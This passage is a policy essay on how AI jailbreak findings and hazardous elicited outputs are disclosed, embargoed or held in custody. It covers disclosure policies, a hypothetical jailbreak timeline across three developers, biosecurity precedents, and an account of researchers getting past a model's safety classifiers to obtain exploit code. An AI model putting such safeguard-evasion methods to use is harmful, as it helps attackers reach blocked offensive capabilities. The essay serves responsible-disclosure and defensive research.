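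They also point out that users of a hosted model often can't tell which version they are using, and that nobody can reproduce the problem after the developer repairs it. A tester under embargo could therefore be unable to prove the claim on publication day. Good records made at the time of the report offer some protection.

Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a proposal by 34 authors that includes a standard form for such records. The form, called an "AI Flaw Report", identifies the system, gives the relevant times, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists the policies it violates. Tags help the developer decide what to fix first. If the flaw is in a model's outputs, the tester should add statistics on how often relevant prompts produce the bad output, so that the developer can distinguish a prompt that works nine times in ten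 from one that worked once by luck.

The same group wants developers to offer safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules of engagement. Without it, researchers may be afraid to report flaws, since a developer could read its terms of service as forbidding the test. The group also wants developers to let testers report anonymously and stay in contact during the repair, which a plain email address does not allow. For flaws that affect several companies, it proposes a central body that would route reports and set the length of each embargo.

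Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has a general policy of telling the developer about a flaw first and publishing no more than 60 days later (*Responsible Disclosure Policy*, August 27, 2026). It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. If the flaw may affect other systems, Transluce may also tell their developers and any other platforms that host the affected model.

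Transluce wrote the policy to be consistent with AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Transluce says requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish and implement a disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they find. The 60-day limit is Transluce's own commitment, and another evaluator might satisfy the requirement with a different one.

The deadline covers only what Transluce calls security vulnerabilities. To qualify, a problem must be reproducible, be widely considered undesirable, give malicious people meaningful help, and have a specific, feasible technical fix. Transluce includes universal jailbreaks and the most severe safeguard failures related to biological or cyber capabilities. It handles most other behavioural problems, such as deception or flattery, case by case. It may publish these without warning the developer, particularly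 if nobody knows how to fix them and disclosure would help customers choose a safer product.

Transluce's definition includes universal jailbreaks, which assumes that developers can fix them, and this is disputed. The definition excludes methods that only make a model better at a dangerous task, because there may be nothing to fix. Those methods fall under the policy's exception for information hazards, which lets Transluce withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good. Examples include specifics that would enable someone to produce a chemical or biological weapon, "especially for open weight models" and other systems that nobody can patch. The exception has no time limit, so Transluce can withhold the most dangerous material indefinitely.

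Another exception applies to testing under contract. Transluce accepts that a non-disclosure agreement may prevent it from following its policy, and says it will then try to follow the policy's spirit. An entrant in OpenAI's bio bounty is in a weaker position than an evaluator who can negotiate the terms before signing.

### Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks

When Anthropic redeployed its model Claude Fable 5, it announced that researchers could submit possible cyber jailbreaks through a dedicated channel on HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes. The announcement does not mention a non-disclosure agreement or give a date after which researchers may publish.

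In the terms of its older, more general bug bounty, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability until it gives written permission. This is an embargo if permission comes promptly, but a researcher who never receives it is in much the same position as someone who signed an agreement with no end date.

Along with the Fable 5 programme, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, from 0 to 4, in which each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four questions:

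- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it

On the last question, a jailbreak that is already public gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Publication can therefore raise a jailbreak's severity even if the model has not changed. This gives the developer a reason to prefer an embargo and to act quickly, because the score could rise on the day the embargo ends.

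The first question also affects how long to keep a jailbreak secret. Anthropic imagines one that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a very serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw before then, so the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, and the same jailbreak would score zero. An embargo could therefore end when widely available tools can do what the jailbreak makes possible, instead of on a fixed date. But a developer could easily argue that this had not happened yet, so someone else would have to decide.

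### One jailbreak, three developers

To see how an embargo could work, suppose an independent tester who has signed no agreement finds a universal jailbreak in a model that developer A hosts on its own servers. The same prompt works on developer B's hosted model and developer C's open-weight model. The tester borrows Transluce's 60-day limit, Project Zero's public list, and Anthropic's new rule of turning to a coordinator after 15 days of silence. The other dates are invented.

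| Day | What happens | Who receives what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The tester reports to A | A receives the exact prompt, the class of method, the success rate, and the model version and time of each test. The tester keeps back a few variants of the prompt. |
| 2 | The tester finds that the prompt works on the other two models and reports to B and C | B and C each receive the prompt, the class of method and the results for their own model |
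| 5 | A and B acknowledge the report, but C does not answer | No new material |
| 7 | The tester adds the case to a public list | The public learns that each developer has an open report, and when its deadline expires |
| 10 | A and B reproduce the failure and rank it | A few named specialists at each company see the hazardous outputs, to judge whether they are correct |
| 17 | The tester asks a coordinator to reach C | The coordinator receives the report that C ignored |
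| 35 | A changes its filters, and the tester tries the variants kept back on day 0 | A receives any variant that still works |
| 60 | B has a partial repair and asks for two more weeks, and the tester agrees | The public learns only that the date has moved |
| 76 | The tester publishes | The public receives the class of method, the success rates and an account of each developer's response |

The prompt variants withheld on day 0 are used to test the repair. A developer that has seen every version of a prompt can block those exact words without fixing the weakness. Transluce reserves the right to withhold some attack strings for this purpose.

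The report to B and C on day 2 is harder to justify. It gives two competitors a working attack on A's model more than a month before A repairs it, and everyone who has the prompt could leak it. But if the tester waits for A's repair, the users of B and C remain exposed for another month to anyone who finds the prompt independently. Someone might also notice that the prompt has stopped working on A's model and try it elsewhere. The tester could reduce the risk by first telling B and C only the class of method, then sending the exact prompt once they confirm that they need it.

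By day 62 each developer has had the 60 days that Transluce's rule would normally allow. Giving developer B more time is defensible because B can show progress. The tester might have refused if B had done nothing, since otherwise any developer could prolong the embargo just by asking.

On day 76 the tester still has to decide whether to publish the exact prompt. If only A and B were affected and both repairs had held, the tester could publish it, and other researchers could study how it worked. But C can't recall the downloaded copies of its model, so the prompt will keep working on them however long the tester waits. The hazardous outputs would stay dangerous even if all three developers had made perfect repairs. A deadline doesn't help with either the prompt or the outputs, so someone has to decide who may hold them and for how long.

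## The case for keeping methods and outputs in custody

An embargo does little good when no repair can make the material safe. Supporters of custody think the holder should show such material only to those who need it, and publish it only when there is good reason to believe it has become safe.

### Decisions that nobody can reverse

Publishing a method is irreversible, whereas a tester who keeps it secret can still publish it later. Keeping that option can be worthwhile even when publication looks likely to do more good than harm.

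Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a new method would seriously help an attacker. If it would, publication costs society 1,000 units. Openness is worth 200 units if the tester publishes now, but only 150 a year from now, because other researchers have to wait. With these invented numbers, the two choices have the following expected values:

*Publish now:* 200 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 100

*Study the method for a year, then publish only if it is harmless:* 0.9 × 150 = 135

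Publishing now has a positive expected value, but waiting a year is better if someone uses that time to find out whether the method is dangerous, because the tester can then avoid the bad case. If nobody does, the tester faces the same risk a year later with less to gain (150 − 100 = 50), and should have published at the start.

The case for custody is strongest when the possible loss is very large. If publishing a method raises the chance of an attack that kills a million people by one in 10,000, the expected loss is 100 lives. A publication that helps a few developers improve their filters would rarely save that many. But the probability and the death toll are both guesses, and the same calculation can justify withholding almost anything if someone assumes a small chance of a large enough disaster.

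MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, faced this difficulty when it tested jailbreaks on eight open-weight models. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged the material by its "worst realistic harm" instead of its typical harm. For each kind of harm, they considered how severe, widespread and reversible it would be, whether the content had any lawful purpose, and how skilled the likely attackers were. They also asked whether attackers lack information or material resources. That question matters a great deal for biology, because a method does little for someone who already knows what to do but can't get a laboratory.

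"Realistic" rules out the most far-fetched disasters, but people can still disagree about which disasters those are.

### How dual-use research review works

Biologists have dealt with this problem for longer than AI developers have. Governments have set up systems to review dual-use research of concern, which is life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) now sets the American rules.

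Research involving a biological agent triggers the policy's review if it could produce one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The definition of that term includes information hazards, so reviewers can consider the danger of spreading a result as well as the danger of a virus escaping.

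If the research aims to produce one of the seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so, the policy classifies it as dangerous gain-of-function research and bars federal funding. If the outcome is only a possibility, the government may fund the work after a review.

| Stage | Who reviews | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the application | The lead researcher, with a committee of at least five specialists at the institution | The researcher states in writing whether the work may fall under the policy. If it may, they weigh its risks and benefits. |
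| Before the grant | A single federal body of officials and outside experts | It makes a recommendation to the funding agency, normally within 90 days |
| During the work | The institution's committee, at least once a year | It checks that the researcher is following the agreed plan for reducing risk, and can revise the plan with the agency's approval |
| Before publication | The journal, if it chooses to | It may ask about the precautions taken and review the manuscript more strictly than usual |

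The risk-reduction plan can require changes to the experiments, better cybersecurity, limits on who may enter the laboratory, and controls on sharing information, including early notice to journals. If work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years. Each year, the federal body may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared that the policy did not apply.

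The policy is much weaker at publication. It only suggests that journals consider a review procedure, although a funding agency can require some precautions about information as a condition of the grant. ASPR's official summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, adds that the policy is not intended to impede researchers' ability to publish. The reviewers' power lies mostly in deciding which experiments go ahead, and blocking an experiment leaves no results to keep secret.

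### Whether the rules reach AI contests

The 2026 policy replaced the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), which took effect on May 6, 2025. An executive order that month suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy. The White House approved the replacement on July 20, 2026, and the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described it as the government's policy in mid-November.

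It is therefore the policy in force in December 2026, but institutions are still implementing it. The policy gave funding agencies until November 17 to issue detailed guidance and research institutions until January 16, 2027 to set up their committees. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that projects the agency has flagged will stay paused until the agency has its own requirements.

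The White House policy on high-risk life sciences does not prohibit work done purely on computers, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person "of concern". The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make such an agent in the laboratory. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, but, as Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out, this does not ban the use of AI in hazardous biological projects. The 2024 policy also left computer models to voluntary guidance.

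A contest like OpenAI's bio bounty, in which entrants only write prompts and read answers, almost certainly falls outside these rules. It would probably be exempt even if the rules covered computer work, because the policy binds institutions that receive federal money and only "strongly encourages" others to follow it. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research, apart from controls on certain listed pathogens and toxins. Custody of contest material in the United States therefore depends mainly on contracts and voluntary standards.

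### Three decisions to withhold

Biologists and chemists have sometimes withheld finished results, and the outcome has depended a good deal on what they planned to do with the results next.

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, submitted papers on how the H5N1 bird flu virus could become transmissible through the air between ferrets. That December a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the details needed to repeat the work. In March 2012 the board read revised manuscripts and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full within months.

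Part of the difficulty was practical. Health officials who monitor bird flu had a good reason to see the missing details, but nobody had a system for giving the details only to them, so the choice was between telling everyone and telling almost no one.

In 2013 scientists at California's public health department reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, but withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin was known to work against it. By 2015 the sequence was public, and other laboratories had removed the reason for withholding it by showing that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin.

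The botulinum case is a good precedent for tying custody to an event, because the scientists had named a specific gap in the defences. It also shows a drawback of custody, since the toxin was less of a threat than they had feared and other scientists could have discovered this more easily with the sequence.

In the third case, scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery company, reported in 2022 that they had taken an AI model designed to help find safe medicines and used it to find toxic molecules. It proposed about 40,000 in less than six hours. The scientists published a warning and the number of molecules, but withheld the molecules and some details of the method.

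A successful entrant in an elicitation contest would face a similar decision. The model had no fault to patch, since it was doing the same kind of search with a different goal. Announcing the result still created an idea hazard, but the scientists evidently thought the warning was worth the risk.

### Tiered access through IBBIS

The fullest working example of custody began with a test of the software that DNA synthesis companies use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and two colleagues used AI in 2023 to write alternative genetic codes for a known toxin, then sent them to four of these companies. Nearly all of the potentially harmful codes passed the screening. When the team took its paper to a workshop that October, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised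 against distributing it.

The team worked with companies that make or use the screening software, and published the work in *Science* two years later as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025). By then the team had tested more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins. According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, developers quickly wrote a fix, but the patched software still missed a small fraction of the variants.

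The team published its main findings but gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. Under an ordinary embargo, it could have published everything once the fix was made. Keeping the material in custody makes sense when a fix is incomplete, because a list of the variants that still get through is more useful to an attacker than the list from before the fix.

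Applicants must give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use of the material. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether each applicant is a legitimate researcher with a relevant project. Successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms. IBBIS sorts the data and code into tiers by hazard, so an applicant who needs only a summary can receive it without the software that produced the sequences.

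The scheme also allows IBBIS to remove the restrictions on material once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS cannot continue. These provisions matter because the hazard could easily outlast the project or the organisation. But no agreement can make a user forget what they have read, so admitting someone is nearly as irreversible as publication, though on a much smaller scale.

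A later study shows how much a team can publish while using such a scheme. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) examined whether someone could evade the repaired software by ordering a dangerous sequence in short pieces. They tested four tools from different providers. Two could reliably detect pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. The other two did less well, but their upgraded versions did better.

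The published article describes the tests and gives each tool's performance, identifying the providers only by number. A DNA company could learn from it that repaired tools can work well. The supplementary files, available only through IBBIS, contain roughly 700,000 pieces from the hazardous set and each tool's result for them, so an attacker who had the files could look up which pieces had passed.

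The scheme has some weaknesses as a model for AI contests. IBBIS, the custodian, is among the study authors' institutions, so it is not a complete outsider. Its experts also have to judge how hazardous something is when the field has little agreement on how to do so. In an account published by the National Academies, Diggans, a co-author of both studies, says the field needs "more formal norms around how we draw lines" between significant information hazards and the rest.

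Vetting can also favour people with familiar credentials. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, which draws on interviews with more than 20 experts, recommends that developers restrict access more tightly for riskier tools but balance security against equitable access. A committee can easily confirm that someone works at a famous university, but it may have more trouble vetting an independent jailbreaker who uses a pseudonym, even if that person is better qualified to study the material.

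### Sorting the material from a contest

The Frontier Model Forum wrote its three reporting tiers (public, trusted networks and private) for tests of AI models' biological abilities, but most material from contests also fits fairly clearly into one of them.

| Contest material | Who would see it under the Forum's tiers | When more people could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact of success | The public, unless it reveals that a particular model has an exploitable weakness | After the repair |
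| Score | The public, in full for a public benchmark and in summary for a private one | Dangerous results may stay restricted |
| General class of method | The public, if the description is broad enough | Further detail stays in trusted networks or private |
| Exact jailbreak prompt | The developer and others who need it to act, such as a security agency | After a patch, or after a preset period such as 12 months |
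| Fine-tuning recipe | Trusted networks for the procedure, but only private parties for the training data | No date |
| Elicited output | No separate entry, but hazardous sample questions go to trusted networks or stay private | No date |

The tiers would sometimes restrict even the news that an attempt had succeeded. If an entrant defeated GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's bounty, announcing it would reveal that a named model had an exploitable weakness in biology, so the Forum would have OpenAI keep the result private until the weakness was fixed. OpenAI's silence about winners would be consistent with this rule, but equally consistent with nobody having won.

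A trusted researcher could see the settings and procedure of a fine-tuning recipe but not the data, and may be unable to reproduce the result without the data. The Forum accepts this limitation partly for safety, because the data could help someone else build a more capable model, and partly because the data may be a company's property, which is not a safety reason.

The Forum's tiers are precautionary, so information moves to a wider tier only when there is high confidence that sharing it is safe. Because experts disagreed about elicitation techniques, the details stayed out of the public tier. If the default had been to disclose, the same disagreement would have led to publication.

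The 12-month example applies to specific vulnerabilities, not to these techniques. A 12-month period is sensible for a hosted model, since the developer will probably have changed the model by then. For an open-weight model, the prompt could still work on every downloaded copy when the period ends. The Forum says only that testers "may" share such information more widely, so a custodian could refuse, but someone would have to decide that before the period ended.

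The MLCommons benchmark, published in October 2026, is an example of custody applied to open-weight models. It used 12 jailbreak techniques and reported results for 11. Across the eight models, unsafe responses rose from about 11% with plain prompts to about 19% with jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues published an overall result for each model, and pooled results across all the models by type of harm and by broad category of attack. They withheld the exact prompts, reusable templates, code, detailed settings and names of the attacks.

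MLCommons keeps this material for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. By publication, one of its member organisations had reviewed the attack code. The archive includes the models' responses and the scoring records, so a reviewer could check the results as well as the attacks.

A list of the attacks that worked best on each model would save an attacker the trouble of trying them all, even though every attack came from published papers, practitioners' reports or outside submissions. Bostrom called this kind of risk an attention hazard. MLCommons also wanted secrecy to stop developers from training their models on the exact test prompts.

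Maple and colleagues vary their disclosure rules by type of harm. For indiscriminate weapons, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than pooled results. They gave child sexual exploitation equal scrutiny, but child-safety experts told them that results for individual models would help organisations that respond to it. MLCommons expects to publish those results in future releases, once it can give reliable margins of error. It is therefore withholding them partly because of concerns about accuracy, and better measurement could allow their release even if the attacks remained dangerous.

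### When review comes too late

Several people usually have a finished result before anyone reviews it. In *The Fauci factor*, Wain-Hobson complains that nobody weighed the risks and benefits of the H5N1 experiments before the controversy broke out, and that the government commissioned a formal assessment only afterwards. Wain-Hobson is a determined critic of this kind of research and doubts that it had much benefit. But even people who supported the experiments could agree that the assessment should have started before the two papers were complete and in dispute.

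Defenders of custody can reply that reviewers now start earlier. The 2026 policy requires a judgement before the researcher applies for funding, and the duty to stop and report covers unexpected results during the work. An AI contest is harder to review in advance because a prompt takes minutes to test and nobody knows which one will work. The organiser can still decide beforehand who will read the outputs, where to store them, and what an entrant should do after an unexpected success.

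OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement settles the question of disclosure early, but crudely, because it covers everything an entrant finds. A more careful agreement could let entrants publish their scores but require them to hand over the exact prompts. Such agreements can't bind jailbreakers who don't enter the contest.

A late review can also be useful if the material has not spread far. The DNA-screening team had already written a paper and brought it to a workshop when it received its advice, but the software companies still had time to produce a fix before the findings appeared in *Science*.

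### Secrets with no end date

Custody can also last much longer than the danger, because keeping a method secret is usually safer for the holder's reputation than releasing it. A holder who releases a method that someone then misuses will get the blame, but hardly anyone will notice the research that secrecy prevented.

Defenders answer that custody need not be permanent just because it has no set end date. It can end when a particular event occurs, as in effect happened with the botulinum sequence, or the holder can have a procedure for removing restrictions, as IBBIS does. MLCommons plans to reconsider its disclosure rules at the next release. Any of these approaches would improve on the open-ended secrecy of OpenAI's bounty.

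Such arrangements work only if someone studies the material while it is kept secret. In the earlier example, a year of secrecy was better than immediate publication because the tester spent the year finding out whether the method was dangerous.

Even a conscientious review can cause harmful delay. Anthony Fauci, then head of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, conceded in 2012 that a dialogue with the public about dangerous experiments could delay the publication of valuable information. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises a similar worry about proposals to restrict access to hazardous biological data, and considers how they would have worked at the start of the pandemic. In an outbreak, thousands of scientists whom no committee has vetted could need the pathogen's genetic sequence.

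A custodian can prepare for emergencies by approving some users in advance and setting up a faster review procedure. The U.S. Government's 2026 policy allows up to 30 days for expedited review of research in a public health emergency. That may be reasonable for a new experiment, but it would be far too slow for a laboratory that needed existing data to develop a test for a spreading disease.

### How much leakage custody can tolerate

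Methods and outputs can be worth keeping in custody even if they are not perfectly safe there. Critics sometimes call custody pointless because no secret is safe forever. They are right that any person who can see the material might leak it, and that any computer that stores it might have a weakness.

The earlier numbers can show roughly how safe it has to be. Let *r* be the chance that a dangerous method leaks during the year of study, and assume that a leak does as much harm as publication. The expected value of custody becomes

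0.9 × 150 − 0.1 × *r* × 1,000 = 135 − 100*r*.

Publishing at once is worth 100, so custody is still the better choice as long as *r* is below 35%. That threshold depends entirely on the invented numbers, but more generally, a moderate risk that some people will find out later can be acceptable if the alternative is to tell everyone today.

A leak may be less harmful than publication if it reaches only one person who can't use it. It may also be worse, because an attacker can use the method while defenders believe it is still secret. A custodian therefore needs records of who has seen which material, and a plan to warn developers if any of it leaks.

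The custodian can lower *r* by sharing less material with fewer people. Someone repairing a filter needs the prompt but may not need the model's answers, while a biologist judging the answers does not need the prompt. Once the specialists have finished, the custodian could delete the most dangerous outputs and keep only their verdicts. This would prevent those outputs from leaking later, but it would also make the result harder to check.

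Secrecy can also fail without a leak, if an attacker finds the same method independently. Good contracts and secure servers can't prevent that. If independent discovery is likely within the year, the custodian is accepting the drawbacks of secrecy for very little protection.

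## How much does a published method add to what attackers already have?

Keeping a method secret protects people only from attackers who would otherwise lack it and could do harm with it. Suppose an attacker succeeds with probability *p*₁ when using the method and *p*₀ when using only the tools already in circulation. Let *P* be the probability that the attacker finds the method, or another that works as well, without help. If the tester withholds the method, the attacker succeeds with probability *Pp*₁ + (1 − *P*)*p*₀. Publication raises this to *p*₁, so the uplift from publication is

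*p*₁ − [*Pp*₁ + (1 − *P*)*p*₀] = (1 − *P*)(*p*₁ − *p*₀).

Publishing a method adds little if other tools already do what it does, if attackers would soon find the method themselves, or if they can't turn its output into an attack.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a dispute over whether a jailbreak gave access to anything new took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks. Anthropic had released the model on June 9 together with Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. The company considers it better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers (smaller AI systems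 that monitor each exchange) to block dangerous requests.

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, about a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* adds that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. An official said the administration then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. on Friday giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat.

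At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working at Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026) was running a script that sent Fable 5 a message every minute, and it stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the order as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

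Much of the government's case reached the public through unnamed sources. They told Axios that Amazon's method gave access to parts of the Mythos model that threatened national security. One official said the administration did not see other models as similar threats because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. Another source complained that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated instead of fixing the problem or pausing access.

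Anthropic disagreed the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, which describes the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The demonstration Anthropic had seen revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic tested this more thoroughly and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Every model Anthropic tried, at least eight including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

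If these tests are right, *p*₁ and *p*₀ are about equal for the tasks in Amazon's report, and publishing the method would have given attackers nothing new for those tasks. But the tests don't show what else the method could have done. The government was worried about the most dangerous work the model could do, and a gap in the safeguards might have allowed that too. Ruling this out would require trying the method on tasks that the other models fail. Anthropic concluded that the method exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but its announcement describes no such attempt.

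Anthropic's classifiers block dangerous requests and also a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak may unlock only requests in this margin, and Anthropic put every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by June 30 in this minor category.

Amazon's researchers obtained exploit code from Fable 5, which fits this account poorly. Anthropic's list of cyber uses, published after the model's return, includes exploit development among the high-risk activities that the model should refuse. The code may have been too simple to matter, since much weaker models could write it, but in that one case the jailbreak seems to have produced something Anthropic meant to block.

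Security specialists outside the two companies disagreed. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had asked the questions a normal defender would ask, and the model had done what Anthropic designed it to do. Moussouris has long experience with vulnerability disclosure, although Anthropic had shown her the report. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* called the government's concern straightforward, because a frontier model that people can jailbreak into offensive work is a national security risk in the wrong hands. On June 26, with Fable 5 still offline, CNAS considered the severity of the jailbreak unresolved.

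That same day the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. *Fable's Return and Fallout* quotes a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, crediting the negotiations with "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier trained to block Amazon's technique. Requests that the classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities. If the aim was to keep those flaws from attackers, the new classifier can't have achieved much.

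### Scoring a jailbreak's severity

In June, the two sides had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale is an attempt to supply one. Reviewers score a jailbreak for capability gain over existing tools, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability.

Unreliable output lowers the score for capability gain, because an attacker who needs an expert to pick out the answers that work has gained less. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero for breadth. Ease of weaponization covers only the work that remains once the attacker has the technique, since discoverability covers how hard it is to get.

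The reviewers add the four scores and convert the total into a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4. But if capability gain is zero, they stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. They can't lower the final level, but they can raise it, for instance because nobody can fix the weakness soon or because the jailbreak has produced one exceptionally dangerous output.

Under these rules, Amazon's technique would probably be CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. IT Brief New Zealand reports two of Anthropic's examples, one from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of a common database attack, like those in ordinary tutorials, is CJS-0.

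The table gives scores for the Log4Shell example, assuming that a jailbreak gets a model to find only that flaw and that every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. The zeros follow from Anthropic's rules, and the other scores are invented.

| Situation | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021, a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
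| December 2021, the technique is public | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Today, confidential or public | 0 | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | CJS-0 |

Publishing the technique in 2021 raises the total from 6 to 10. Publishing it today makes no difference, because the reviewers stop at capability gain and do not consider discoverability.

Because the levels rise so steeply, adding scores has roughly the effect of multiplying risks. This is a sensible way to treat publication, which does no harm if the technique is useless and a great deal if it is powerful. It also means that a confidential jailbreak can score zero for discoverability and still have a high total risk score from the other three axes. That total is valid only while the jailbreak stays secret.

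On the scale, a technique counts as equally exposed whether someone has published its general principle or the exact prompt, provided attackers can obtain it easily either way. CNAS proposes a finer measure called diffusion, which runs from a method that only one sophisticated team can reproduce, to one that moderately capable groups share among themselves, to open publication of the technique, and then of the prompt. A tester choosing how much to reveal would find this more useful, because it distinguishes a description of the technique from a prompt an attacker can paste.

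In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released a similar scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. It is open for comment until December 21, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reviewers give four scores from 0 to 3, and capability gain sets limits on the final rating. A jailbreak scores 0 for ease of discovery if finding it takes a lot of money, privileged access or specialised infrastructure, and 3 if anyone can look it up. Publishing a jailbreak could therefore raise this score from 0 to 3.

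Both scales measure a jailbreak against whatever is already available to attackers, which changes over time. The Forum's example is a jailbroken model that can knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. The jailbreak adds nothing for an attacker who can already hire someone to do this, unless the model does it better. This is the right comparison for judging uplift, but if one developer's model is badly protected, every other developer can truthfully call a similar jailbreak of its own model minor. As a result, severity ratings can fall across the industry while attackers become more capable.

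Publishing a method can also raise the baseline of what attackers already have. Petrov and Volkov's team more than doubled GPT-4o's published score on a set of hacking exercises through better elicitation. If someone publishes a method that does the same for an open-weight model, everyone permanently gains access to the stronger version, and other models' jailbreaks look less severe by comparison. Neither scale would count the publication as an incident, because a method that only improves performance doesn't break a safeguard.

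### The chance that attackers find the method themselves

The simplest model of independent discovery assumes that attackers find a method at a constant average rate *r*, so that the search is no more likely to succeed tomorrow than today. The chance that at least one attacker has the method after time *t* is then

*P* = 1 − *e*^(−*rt*).

If attackers obtain the method at a rate of 0.1 a month, there is a 26% chance that one already has it when a three-month embargo ends, and a 70% chance after a year.

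Software flaws provide a real figure for comparison. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 exploits for flaws that their holders had kept secret. They estimated that other people discover and disclose about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. That is about 0.005 a month, a twentieth of the rate in the first example. At that rate, the chance of rediscovery would be 1.5% by the end of a three-month embargo and would take about five years to reach 25%.

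RAND's figure is probably too low here. It counts flaws that someone else made public, but attackers who find one usually keep quiet. It also predates AI tools that search for bugs, and Anthropic gave more frequent rediscovery as one reason for shortening its deadlines on software bugs.

The two rates differ enough to change the decision. In the earlier example of a year's custody, publishing at once became the better choice if the chance of a leak exceeded 35%. If independent discovery did as much harm as a leak, the corresponding threshold would be a discovery rate of about 0.036 a month, which is well above RAND's rate and well below 0.1. Secrecy can still be worthwhile at a somewhat higher rate, because a lone attacker who finds a method usually does less damage than publication, which gives the method to everyone.

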